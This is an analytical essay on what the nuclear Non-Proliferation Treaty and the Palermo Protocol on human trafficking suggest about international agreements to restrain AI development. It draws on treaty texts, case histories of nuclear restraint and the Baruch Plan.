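# What nuclear non-proliferation and anti-trafficking treaties show about global coordination on dangerous technologies

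## The treaties and the argument drawn from them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Palermo Protocol, first signed in Palermo, Italy, in December 2000, is a worldwide agreement against trafficking in persons, which means recruiting, moving or holding people by force, fraud or abuse of power to exploit them. Almost every government has joined both. Each deals with a grave danger that no country can suppress alone, so people debating whether the world could limit artificial intelligence (AI) by agreement look to the record of such treaties, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

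One side holds that the NPT kept the bomb from most of the states that might have built it, and that governments could restrain AI too. The website If Anyone Builds It hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model agreement against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). Its preamble cites "the precedent of prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements". In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher lists the NPT as a precedent alongside the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sceptics answer that nine states have nuclear weapons, and that traffickers still operate although nearly every government has promised to punish them. In their draft United Nations resolution, *Improving the coordination of efforts against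 trafficking in persons* (2025), Belarus, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela voiced concern about the problem "despite sustained measures" against it.

Both positions appeared in the comments on Grace's (2022) essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. The essay argued that people who fear AI should consider slowing it down, and named nuclear non-proliferation as one of the "impressive things" on which the world has coordinated. One reader found the nuclear example odd, since countries had held back civilian nuclear power while weapons faced comparatively few obstacles. Another replied that scholars of international relations treat the NPT as a standard case of success, because people in the 1960s expected many more nuclear-armed states and the treaty essentially stopped new ones from appearing. A sceptic accepted that this had been enough for nuclear weapons, at least so far, but doubted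 that it would be enough for AI. The sceptic pointed out that five states had the bomb before the treaty, around four got it afterwards, and the arms race still produced thousands of warheads. Nobody would call that record a success, the sceptic argued, if the first nuclear explosion had set fire to the atmosphere.

A defender of the treaty answered that its aim reflected the fact that five states already had the bomb when it was signed. If none had, the defender argued, the treaty would have aimed to keep the number at zero and could have used the same system of mutual checking. The sceptic doubted that the Cold War rivals would have accepted such a deal. The two sides agreed on most of the facts about who has the bomb, but differed over what would count as success and what governments would have done under a greater threat.

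### The bargain in the NPT

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations, has eleven articles and divides countries into two classes. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

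In Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all of its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no equivalent duty at home, but every party agrees not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. The article also requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's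 economic or technological development.

Two further articles set out what the non-nuclear states received in return. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and obliges all parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. These provisions are in tension with Article II, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

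The treaty's promise to negotiate disarmament is deliberately vague. Kutchesfahani (2018) recounts in *The NPT at 50* that India and Sweden wanted a package that tied non-proliferation to measures such as a freeze on weapons production. The United States and the Soviet Union would not accept it, so Mexico proposed a duty to negotiate instead. That duty has no starting date, no one to verify disarmament and no consequence for keeping the weapons. The non-nuclear states also asked for guarantees against nuclear attack and did not get them. Argentina's ambassador called the arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed". Kutchesfahani, who defends the treaty, thinks it might never have existed if the non-nuclear states had insisted on specifics.

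Article X allows any party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. The departing state judges its own reasons, and the article sets no penalty for leaving and then building a bomb. North Korea is the only state to have left. It gave notice in 1993, suspended it during talks with the United States, and in 2003 announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, which by Kutchesfahani's account gave the Security Council one day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

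North Korea is one of four nuclear-armed states outside the five that the treaty recognises. The others, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, and Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. A Brookings round-up of expert opinion (2020) put Israel at almost 100 warheads, India and Pakistan at roughly 150 to 300 each, and North Korea at perhaps a couple of dozen. The United States and Russia held more than 90 percent of the world's warheads.

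The exit clause has become relevant again. Iranian legislators were debating withdrawal from the NPT by mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently, NEWSru.co.il reported in *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

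Iran had already been the sticking point that spring, when the parties met in New York for their five-yearly review of the treaty and failed, for the third review in a row, to agree on a consensus document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the Iran conflict as the main cause of the failure, because delegates could not agree on a paragraph about Iranian non-compliance. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concluded that states still support the treaty strongly in words but follow through weakly. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards that the failure did not change anyone's legal duties.

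### What the Palermo Protocol requires

The United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000), to give the Palermo Protocol its formal title, supplements a broader convention against transnational organised crime. Its most influential provision is a definition. Under Article 3, trafficking of an adult has three elements:

- an act: recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person;
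- a means: force or the threat of it, other coercion, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability, or payment to someone who controls the victim;
- a purpose: exploitation, which includes at least sexual exploitation, forced labour, slavery and similar practices, servitude and the removal of organs.

If a recruiter promises a man a restaurant job abroad and then forces him to work unpaid on a fishing boat, the recruitment is the act, the false promise is the means, and forced labour is the purpose. The victim's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant if the recruiter used any of the listed means. If the victim is under eighteen, prosecutors need to show only the act and the purpose.

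The duties that follow cover prosecution, protection and prevention, and they differ considerably in strength. The wording on prosecution is firm. Each party "shall adopt" the laws it needs to criminalise trafficking, attempting it, taking part as an accomplice and directing others to commit it. The wording on protection is softer. Governments must give victims information about court proceedings and a legal possibility of compensation, but they need only "consider" providing housing, counselling and medical care, or letting victims stay in the country. Even so, Australia declared when it joined that it accepted no new duty to admit or keep anyone. For prevention, parties must establish policies against trafficking, act on the poverty that makes people vulnerable, and discourage demand for exploited labour and sex, but the text sets no targets for any of this.

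The Protocol also does not provide for inspectors or penalties. If two parties disagree about its meaning and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, one can take the other to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. However, Article 15 lets a state opt out of that procedure when it joins, and many did, including China, Colombia, Cuba and Algeria.

In 2020 the parties to the parent convention launched a peer review system that also covers the Protocol. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime describes the country reviews as desk reviews, meaning that reviewers work from documents. There are no site visits, and governments face no sanction for missing deadlines. Tennant (2026), writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research and advocacy group, found that after six years only four of roughly 180 countries (Estonia, Israel, Italy and Canada)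 had finished the opening stage. Tennant calculated that at the pace of completed reviews so far, the process would take 700 years to be 70 percent complete. Tennant calls the calculation crude, but even the most generous version gave more than thirty years.

### Restraining governments and policing private people

The NPT mainly restrains governments. Building a bomb takes a decision by a state, and a non-nuclear party that decides to build one breaks the treaty. The Protocol requires governments to police private individuals. A trafficker in Italy breaks Italian criminal law, but the crime does not put Italy in breach of the Protocol. A government could pass every required law, enforce it honestly and still have thousands of victims on its territory.

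So trafficking may persist because states promised too little, and its persistence alone does not show that they broke their promises. Similarly, because the NPT's promise is to abstain, a finding that most governments kept it is little evidence of how well they control what other people do. The distinction between a state's own conduct and that of the people it must control is not always clear. The NPT also obliges states to control what their companies export, and some officials profit from the crimes they are supposed to suppress. Tennant argues that organised crime now has clearer links to parts of the state than it had in 2000, which gives more governments a reason to avoid scrutiny.

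### Four meanings of "the treaty worked"

People who call a treaty a success may mean that many states joined it, that its members complied with it, that it changed what they did, or that it kept the danger at a tolerable level. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and much of the disagreement over precedents for AI comes from confusing them.

Membership is the easiest to establish, because the United Nations keeps lists. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the number of parties to the NPT at 191. The United Nations' status list for the Palermo Protocol showed 182 in late 2024, including the European Union. A state that has signed a treaty becomes a party only once it ratifies, which binds it to the terms. Uganda signed the Protocol in December 2000 but did not ratify it until March 2024. Long lists are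 weak evidence of anything beyond membership, because a government gives up little by joining if it never wanted what the treaty forbids. Three of the governments that did want the bomb never joined the NPT.

Compliance means behaviour that matches the rules, whatever its cause. A small country with no reactors and no enemies complies with Article II of the NPT by doing nothing. Evidence of compliance comes from the IAEA's inspection records and, for trafficking, from surveys of national laws and prosecutions. States that ratify a treaty do not always pass the laws it requires. *Is the UNTOC working* (2024), an assessment of the parent convention by GI-TOC, the group for which Tennant writes, found that "Ratification does not mean legislation".

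Whether a treaty changed behaviour is much harder to settle, because the answer depends on what states would have done without it. Defenders of the NPT usually cite a forecast that President Kennedy made in 1963. Kutchesfahani reports it as 21 additional nuclear states within a decade. In the Brookings collection, Steven Pifer gives it as up to 20 nuclear-armed states by 1975, and Michael O'Hanlon as at least a couple of dozen by the twenty-first century. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, well below any of these figures, but Kennedy's worry is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, and other causes were at work. Robert Einhorn, in the same collection, credits the treaty, its inspections and the threat of sanctions with preventing the spread Kennedy predicted. Yet he also calls American security guarantees "the critical factor" in Japan's and South Korea's decisions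 to forgo nuclear weapons.

The fall in warhead numbers raises the same difficulty. Kutchesfahani credits the treaty with part of the 85 percent cut in the global stockpile, but notes that the total did not begin to fall until 1988, eighteen years after the treaty took effect. O'Hanlon gives most of the credit to superpower arms control and the end of the Cold War. Case histories can help by showing what leaders considered when they made their decisions, and statistical studies can help by comparing members with similar non-members. Formal models are more limited, showing only the conditions under which an agreement could change a government's choice.

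To judge whether the danger stayed tolerable, we need counts of weapons or estimates of how many victims there are, and a view of how much harm is too much. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Pifer adds that deterrence almost failed several times, so part of that record may be luck. A treaty can also change behaviour and still leave the danger too high, which was roughly the sceptic's complaint in the comments on Grace's essay. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, an agreement that let nine states build one would have failed, however many other states it had stopped. But if the danger from AI grows with the number of states and companies that have it, the same agreement would be very valuable.

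## Case histories of states that gave up, avoided or built nuclear weapons

President Kennedy's 1963 forecast of nuclear proliferation was conditional, though later retellings tend to omit the condition. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Moments later he gave a range of 15, 20 or 25 countries at some point in the 1970s. He meant success in banning nuclear tests, which a reporter had just asked about, so he was using the numbers to argue for a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier Kennedy forecast that was also too high. He predicted that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964, when five had weapons.

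American intelligence agencies were less alarmed. Three months after the press conference, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) named eight more countries that could build the bomb within a decade: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. The agencies believed that only China had started and that Israel would probably try unless outside pressure deterred it. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) notes that they expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years, whereas in 1957 they had been almost certain that more and more countries would get the bomb. Their 1963 forecast, made five years before the NPT existed, was nearly right. China tested a device in 1964, Israel had a weapon by about 1967, and India held its first test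 in May 1974, eleven months after the ten years ran out.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 against what the countries went on to do, and found almost 80 percent of them correct. The share that were correct rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, according to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. Most of the early errors were false alarms about countries such as Belgium, Canada, Italy and Sweden. The agencies still made mistakes after that. In 1964 they gave India a better than even chance of soon building a bomb and thought Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided whether to build one, according to a release by the National Security Archive (2012).

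So the gap between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine is a poor measure of what the NPT achieved. The June 1963 estimate is a better baseline, and it leaves a much smaller gap that the treaty could account for, at least up to 1973. But the analysts warned that the number could rise quickly if existing restraints stopped working, and Washington was already trying to strengthen them, so the estimate doesn't show what would have happened without non-proliferation policy. Soon afterwards, an expert panel told the US government in the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* that a major American effort had a good chance of halting or slowing the spread.

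### Counting the programmes

According to the most widely used count, Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), thirty-one countries at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Those ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa. Our World in Data (2025) notes that there have never been more than nine nuclear-armed countries at once.

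These totals depend on definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek, says a country is "considering" weapons if its leaders examine whether to seek them, "pursuing" them if it has an active programme, and "possessing" them once it has a device it can deliver. A test is neither necessary nor sufficient for possession. Requiring one would reduce the total from ten to eight, because neither Israel nor South Africa has openly tested a weapon. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* also lists eight countries as having acquired and tested weapons. Including Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons on their soil, would raise the total from ten to thirteen. Our World in Data leaves them out because they never had operational control of those weapons.

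The definitions also affect how common restraint appears. Of the 31 countries that explored the option, 21 (about two-thirds) stopped short of a weapon, compared with only 7 of the 17 that launched a programme. The count of 17 is itself uncertain, since a second published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16. Jo and Gartzke, two political scientists with a rival dataset, date a programme from the year a country's highest decision-maker authorised it, but governments rarely publish such orders. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that start and end dates are ambiguous and that researchers seldom check whether other codings would change their results.

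If the NPT caused a country's restraint, we would expect the country to join first and stop its weapons work afterwards. The order varies.

| Country | Joined the NPT | Ended weapons work or gave up weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1970 | Government ruled out weapons in 1968 |
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1988, after an earlier halt in the 1970s |
| South Korea | 1975 | 1976 |
| South Africa | 1991 | 1989–91 |
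| Belarus | 1993 | Last Soviet warheads left in 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1994 | Last Soviet warheads left in 1995 |
| Ukraine | 1994 | Last Soviet warheads left in 1996 |
| Argentina | 1995 | 1990 |
| Brazil | 1998 | 1990 |

### Sweden

Sweden is the clearest case of a rich country that was capable of building nuclear weapons but decided against it. Its officers wanted the weapons to use against a Soviet invasion, and according to the National Security Archive, the military ran covert weapons research through the 1950s and 1960s. In 1957 American analysts thought Sweden would probably produce its first weapons in about 1961. By 1963 the CIA believed Sweden could test a device two or three years after deciding to, but observed that the Social Democratic government kept announcing that a decision was close and then putting it off.

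Historians usually give three reasons why Sweden did not build nuclear weapons. A nuclear force would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional arms, the governing party and much of the public opposed it, and Swedish planners privately expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union despite the country's neutrality. The government ruled out nuclear weapons in 1968, the year the NPT opened for signature, and Sweden formalized that decision by joining the treaty.

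The treaty talks may still have helped. The 1963 estimate predicted that pressure on the Swedish government to settle the question would grow without progress towards a test ban or wider disarmament. It also predicted that an agreement against the spread of weapons would strengthen domestic opposition wherever it already existed. Swedish diplomats were helping to negotiate such an agreement, which gave opponents of the bomb a reason to ask for a delay that worked in their favour.

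### South Korea and Taiwan

Both governments depended on the United States for their defence and began weapons work when they doubted they could rely on American protection. South Korea's President Park Chung-hee started a programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew an army division, and arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned South Korea in 1975 and 1976 that going ahead would endanger the whole security relationship, as well as loans for power reactors, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

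Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test. It ratified the NPT in 1970 but continued the work, using a research reactor from Canada. In the 1970s, under American pressure, it promised to stop, but it later resumed on a smaller scale. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, which made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

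*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a regular American method: when an ally considers nuclear weapons, Washington threatens to reduce its protection or offers to increase it. Protection alone is a less convincing explanation for restraint. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010), a review of research on why states abstained, reports the political scientist Etel Solingen's objection that American or Soviet commitments did not stop North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan. South Korea and Taiwan also had American commitments when they began their weapons programs, and the prospect of losing that protection changed their policy.

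Solingen also argues that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan decided to stay non-nuclear before they ratified the NPT, and did so because their ruling coalitions wanted trade and foreign investment. This is hard to reconcile with the dates for South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea ratified in April 1975, while it was still trying to buy the French plant, and Taiwan was experimenting with plutonium years after it joined. Their leaders may have broadly chosen open economies earlier, but they had not yet ruled out the bomb. In both countries, the treaty mainly gave legal backing to outside pressure. American officials could demand inspections and an end to suspicious work by pointing to a promise the government had already made.

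### Argentina and Brazil

In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) found little support for the common account that Argentina and Brazil were rivals who pulled back from an arms race once civilians replaced their generals. Their case notes describe two governments that worked together against the NPT, which both called discriminatory, and that wanted nuclear technology mainly for national autonomy. In 1973 Argentina chose a Canadian reactor over a German offer that included the latest enrichment technology, an odd choice for a government seeking a bomb. Monteiro and Debs nevertheless date the military side of Argentina's programme to 1968–90, because the country opened a plutonium separation plant in 1968 and renounced nuclear tests in 1990. A country can therefore be counted in the statistics as having given up the bomb even though it may never have wanted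 one.

Export controls had mixed results in Argentina and Brazil. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States pressed suppliers to limit nuclear exports to both countries, and a 1978 US law cut off enriched uranium to countries outside the NPT. Argentina responded by starting a secret enrichment plant, which became public in 1983. Brazil's navy directed the construction of an enrichment facility outside international inspection, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

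Argentina and Brazil moved away from nuclear weapons mostly through agreements with each other. Their military governments agreed in 1980 to cooperate on nuclear fuel. Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's first civilian president after the dictatorship, worried about how Brazil and the United States saw his country's nuclear programme, and in 1985 he set up a joint nuclear committee with President José Sarney of Brazil. From 1987 the two presidents visited each other's restricted facilities. In November 1990 their successors promised to renounce nuclear tests, draft a mutual inspection agreement and accept IAEA safeguards, and a joint inspection agency followed in 1991. Civilian rule sped up a rapprochement that had begun under the generals, and both countries joined the NPT only after it was complete. Joining the treaty formalised a decision they had already made, though they had made it partly to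 be in good standing with Washington, which by then treated NPT membership as a test.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six bombs in secret during the late 1970s and 1980s, when it was fighting Cuban-backed forces in Angola and was diplomatically isolated because of apartheid. President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle the bombs in 1989, the year an essay on the history site Bunk gives for the dismantling itself. The work was finished by the time South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993.

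By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and South Africa's government wanted to end its isolation. Some historians add that it did not want to hand the weapons to a successor government led by the African National Congress. None of these motives came from the treaty, which had not stopped South Africa from building the bombs, but the treaty did shape how the country disarmed. Because of the treaty's 1967 cutoff, South Africa could join only without its weapons, and membership brought in inspectors who could confirm that they were gone.

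### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three sent the weapons to Russia and joined the NPT as non-nuclear states. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and gave similar assurances to Belarus and Kazakhstan. The memorandum did not commit anyone to defend the three states.

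Potter, who studied all three decisions, concluded that the NPT was a secondary factor. Ukrainian leaders thought their country's main dangers were economic collapse and separatism in Crimea, which a nuclear arsenal would not have helped with, and they knew that foreign money and technology depended on giving up the warheads. Kazakhstan's leaders were in less of a hurry to disarm because the weapons were useful for bargaining, but they accepted the American argument that their civilian nuclear industry needed non-nuclear status. In Belarus the head of state, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who considered the weapons immoral and unnecessary. Economic incentives therefore explain Ukraine's decision much better than Belarus's. Under the same NPT cutoff that South Africa had faced, the three states could join the treaty only without nuclear weapons, so Western governments could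 press for disarmament by asking them to join.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine, long held up as a model of disarmament in return for security assurances, is now the standard example of such assurances proving worthless. Knox (2022) argues in *The World's Most Important Nuclear Treaty Faces New Threats, Familiar Failures* that Russia shook the norms underlying the whole non-proliferation system by using nuclear threats to shield an attack on a non-nuclear state.

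Ukraine might not have been safe even if it had kept its nuclear weapons, contrary to the popular view. Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to take control of the warheads and then maintain them during an economic collapse, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. Nobody can say whether the result would have been a working deterrent or an earlier war. Even so, governments now asked to disarm in exchange for security assurances have seen Russia break the written assurance it gave Ukraine, and they will ask for firmer guarantees.

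### India, Pakistan and Israel

The three countries that never joined the NPT broke no promise under it by building nuclear weapons. Israel built them for security, and Brewer and colleagues cite it as an example of a state that turned to the bomb because its neighbours' conventional forces outnumbered its own. Its weapons programme at Dimona centred on a French-designed reactor. American presidents pressed for inspections there during the 1960s, but from 1969 Washington stopped pushing Israel to sign the NPT. Israel neither tested nor declared its weapons, a limited restraint that rests on an understanding with the United States.

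India moved towards nuclear weapons slowly. In 1963 the CIA thought a weapons programme unlikely while Jawaharlal Nehru was prime minister, because of its cost and strong political resistance, but it also saw that India was preparing the option. India had a research reactor from Canada that could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The reactor was under safeguards only because it used heavy water from the United States, which India would soon be able to replace with its own. Nehru died in May 1964, and China tested a nuclear weapon that October. India refused to sign the NPT, and in 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor, which it called a peaceful test. It did not have weapons ready to deliver until the late 1980s, and it tested again in 1998.

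American analysts had expected Pakistan to follow India. Pakistan's programme began in 1972, after a war in which it lost what is now Bangladesh, and became more urgent after India's first nuclear test. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, brought home centrifuge designs from a Dutch firm, and Pakistan bought the parts through front companies. The United States cut off aid in 1979, then restored it when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested in May 1998, about two weeks after India tested again.

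India's 1974 nuclear explosion embarrassed Canada and the United States, which had supplied a reactor and heavy water for peaceful purposes under agreements that did not clearly rule out a "peaceful" bomb. In 1975 seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Before a member exports anything on a common list of nuclear materials and equipment, the buyer's government must promise not to use it for any nuclear explosion, accept IAEA safeguards on it, guard it properly and ask permission before passing it on. Members also agreed to be especially careful with technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Since 1992 they have generally required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, which every non-nuclear member of the NPT already accepts.

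The guidelines are not a treaty, so each government applies them through its own export laws, and the group cannot punish a member that ignores them. This informality made it easier for France to take part from the beginning, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. The informality also made exceptions easy. In 2008 the members agreed, at American urging, to let India buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons. This gave India, which was outside the NPT, much of what other countries had received for joining. The guidelines were also limited in scope. Many of the parts Pakistan sought to buy were ordinary industrial goods that the early lists did not cover.

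### What the sequence leaves open

These histories offer little evidence that the NPT persuaded governments that wanted nuclear weapons to stop pursuing them. Potter quotes Lawrence Scheinman, a non-proliferation scholar who reviewed such decisions in the 1990s, as saying that something other than the treaty can explain virtually all of them. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist whom Potter also cites, goes further and argues that the treaty looks successful because few leaders ever wanted nuclear weapons.

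Scheinman still considered the treaty necessary, and the two views are compatible. Some of the influence credited to "American pressure" or "domestic opposition" may have come from the treaty, which gave diplomats a promise to invoke and opponents at home an argument. Maria Rost Rublee's research on Japan and Egypt, which Potter also discusses, describes commitments that "grew legs" as officials acquired budgets and careers that depended on keeping them. Case histories are a good way to find mechanisms like these, because archives and interviews record who argued what and when.

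Case studies are much worse at showing how often a mechanism operates. Researchers write about countries that came close to the bomb, and seldom about those that never considered it. If the treaty had most of its effect on the second group, case studies would miss it. Work by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, which Potter summarises, gives some reason to think it did. The share of states with nuclear weapons activities has fallen since 1960, and they suggest that countries which became independent after a 1961 UN resolution against the spread of the bomb saw non-nuclear status as normal. But that shift began before the NPT, so the treaty can have caused only part of it.

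Case histories can't show what would have happened without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judges that the NPT probably did hold back proliferation, since inspections make a secret programme riskier. But it concedes that there is no trace of programmes that governments never started for fear of being caught. We can say with some confidence that other causes would have been enough without the treaty in Sweden and Argentina. South Korea and Taiwan are harder to judge, because American threats might have worked without the treaty, but they might also have been harder to justify to an ally that had not promised to forgo nuclear weapons.

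### The debate in South Korea since 2023

South Korea is now the most prominent test of these explanations. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that the country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT in return for a larger say in American nuclear planning. This is the offer of increased protection that Brewer and colleagues describe. About three-quarters of South Koreans still told pollsters in 2025 that they favoured a national bomb, but Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected the idea.

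South Korea faces much the same obstacles to building nuclear weapons as it did in the 1970s, and some have grown. It gets around 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear reactors and imports their enriched fuel, which suppliers could cut off if it left the treaty. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that civilian nuclear programmes create political obstacles to weapons for reasons like this. But American threats to withdraw protection are less effective against an ally that already doubts the protection will last. Brewer and colleagues also warned that Washington might let its allies acquire technology that would shorten the path to a bomb, in order to strengthen them against China and Russia. The United States had forced Park to give up plutonium separation, but in November 2025 it agreed to support South Korea's efforts to obtain both that and uranium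 enrichment for civilian use. It also approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines.

Leaders in Poland and Saudi Arabia have made similar arguments. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at options related to nuclear weapons, with Russia at war in neighbouring Ukraine and American support in doubt. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that the kingdom would get a nuclear weapon if Iran did. Neither country has announced a nuclear weapons programme.

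## Case histories of limits the nuclear powers accepted on themselves

The NPT required little of Washington and Moscow, since both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries and neither had to scrap a missile to do so. Limiting their own arsenals was harder, because each had to forgo weapons while trusting or checking that its main enemy was doing the same. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, would face this harder problem if they tried to restrain each other.

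Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give one reason for the difference. A tenth nuclear state would shift the balance of power much less than the first one did, so a major power loses less when a small country cheats than when its rival does. They also argue that the major powers have never clearly agreed to hold back a powerful military technology without having another weapon to use in its place. If they are right, an agreement between the leading AI powers to hold back would be the first of its kind.

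### The Baruch Plan

The first and most ambitious attempt came in March 1946, when a group of American scientists and officials under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still operate safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. The group had considered leaving the dangerous plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but saw "no prospect of security" in that. Inspectors at a national enrichment plant would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the uranium, which would be unnecessary if only the authority could enrich uranium, because any national plant would then be a violation.

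President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added his own demand that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed most about who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, countries would accept a survey of their uranium and then hand over their mines and plants in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would remain.

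Either order would have left one side vulnerable. Baruch's order would have opened the Soviet Union's mines, factories and secret bomb project to foreigners while the United States still had the world's only nuclear weapons. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post, describes the American offer as "a pinky promise" to disarm eventually. Gromyko's order would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

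The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode from 1944 to 1951. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they blame the failure on the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will see any similar AI proposal the same way. Fairer terms might not have helped, because Stalin had made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted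 any plan that stopped the work.

### Limits that each side could check from a distance

The agreements that followed were much more modest, and both sides already had the bomb when they made them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The United States asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union, which suspected that the inspectors would be spies, offered three, so the treaty left out underground tests. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive debris.

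The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been turning up in milk and in children's teeth. It did not stop the development of new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

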